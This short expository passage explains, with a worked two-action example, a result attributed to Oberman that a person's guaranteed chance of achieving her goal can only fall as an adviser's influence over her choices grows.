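Suppose a person has two possible actions, only one of which gives her what she wants, and she follows an adviser's suggestion a fraction ε of the time. The adviser may always suggest the wrong action, so she can guarantee success only with probability 1 − ε. If ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5, her guarantee falls from 0.9 to 0.5, whichever action she wanted. Oberman proves a general version for advisers that can recommend anything the person could have done herself. As the adviser's influence grows, her guarantee can only fall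 or stay the same. This holds for every goal she might have, so the conclusion doesn't require a distribution over goals.

When the effects differ between goals, Oberman falls back on the person's original utility function. That makes sense for one person whose wants are known, but it would make every goal-tracking score 0.
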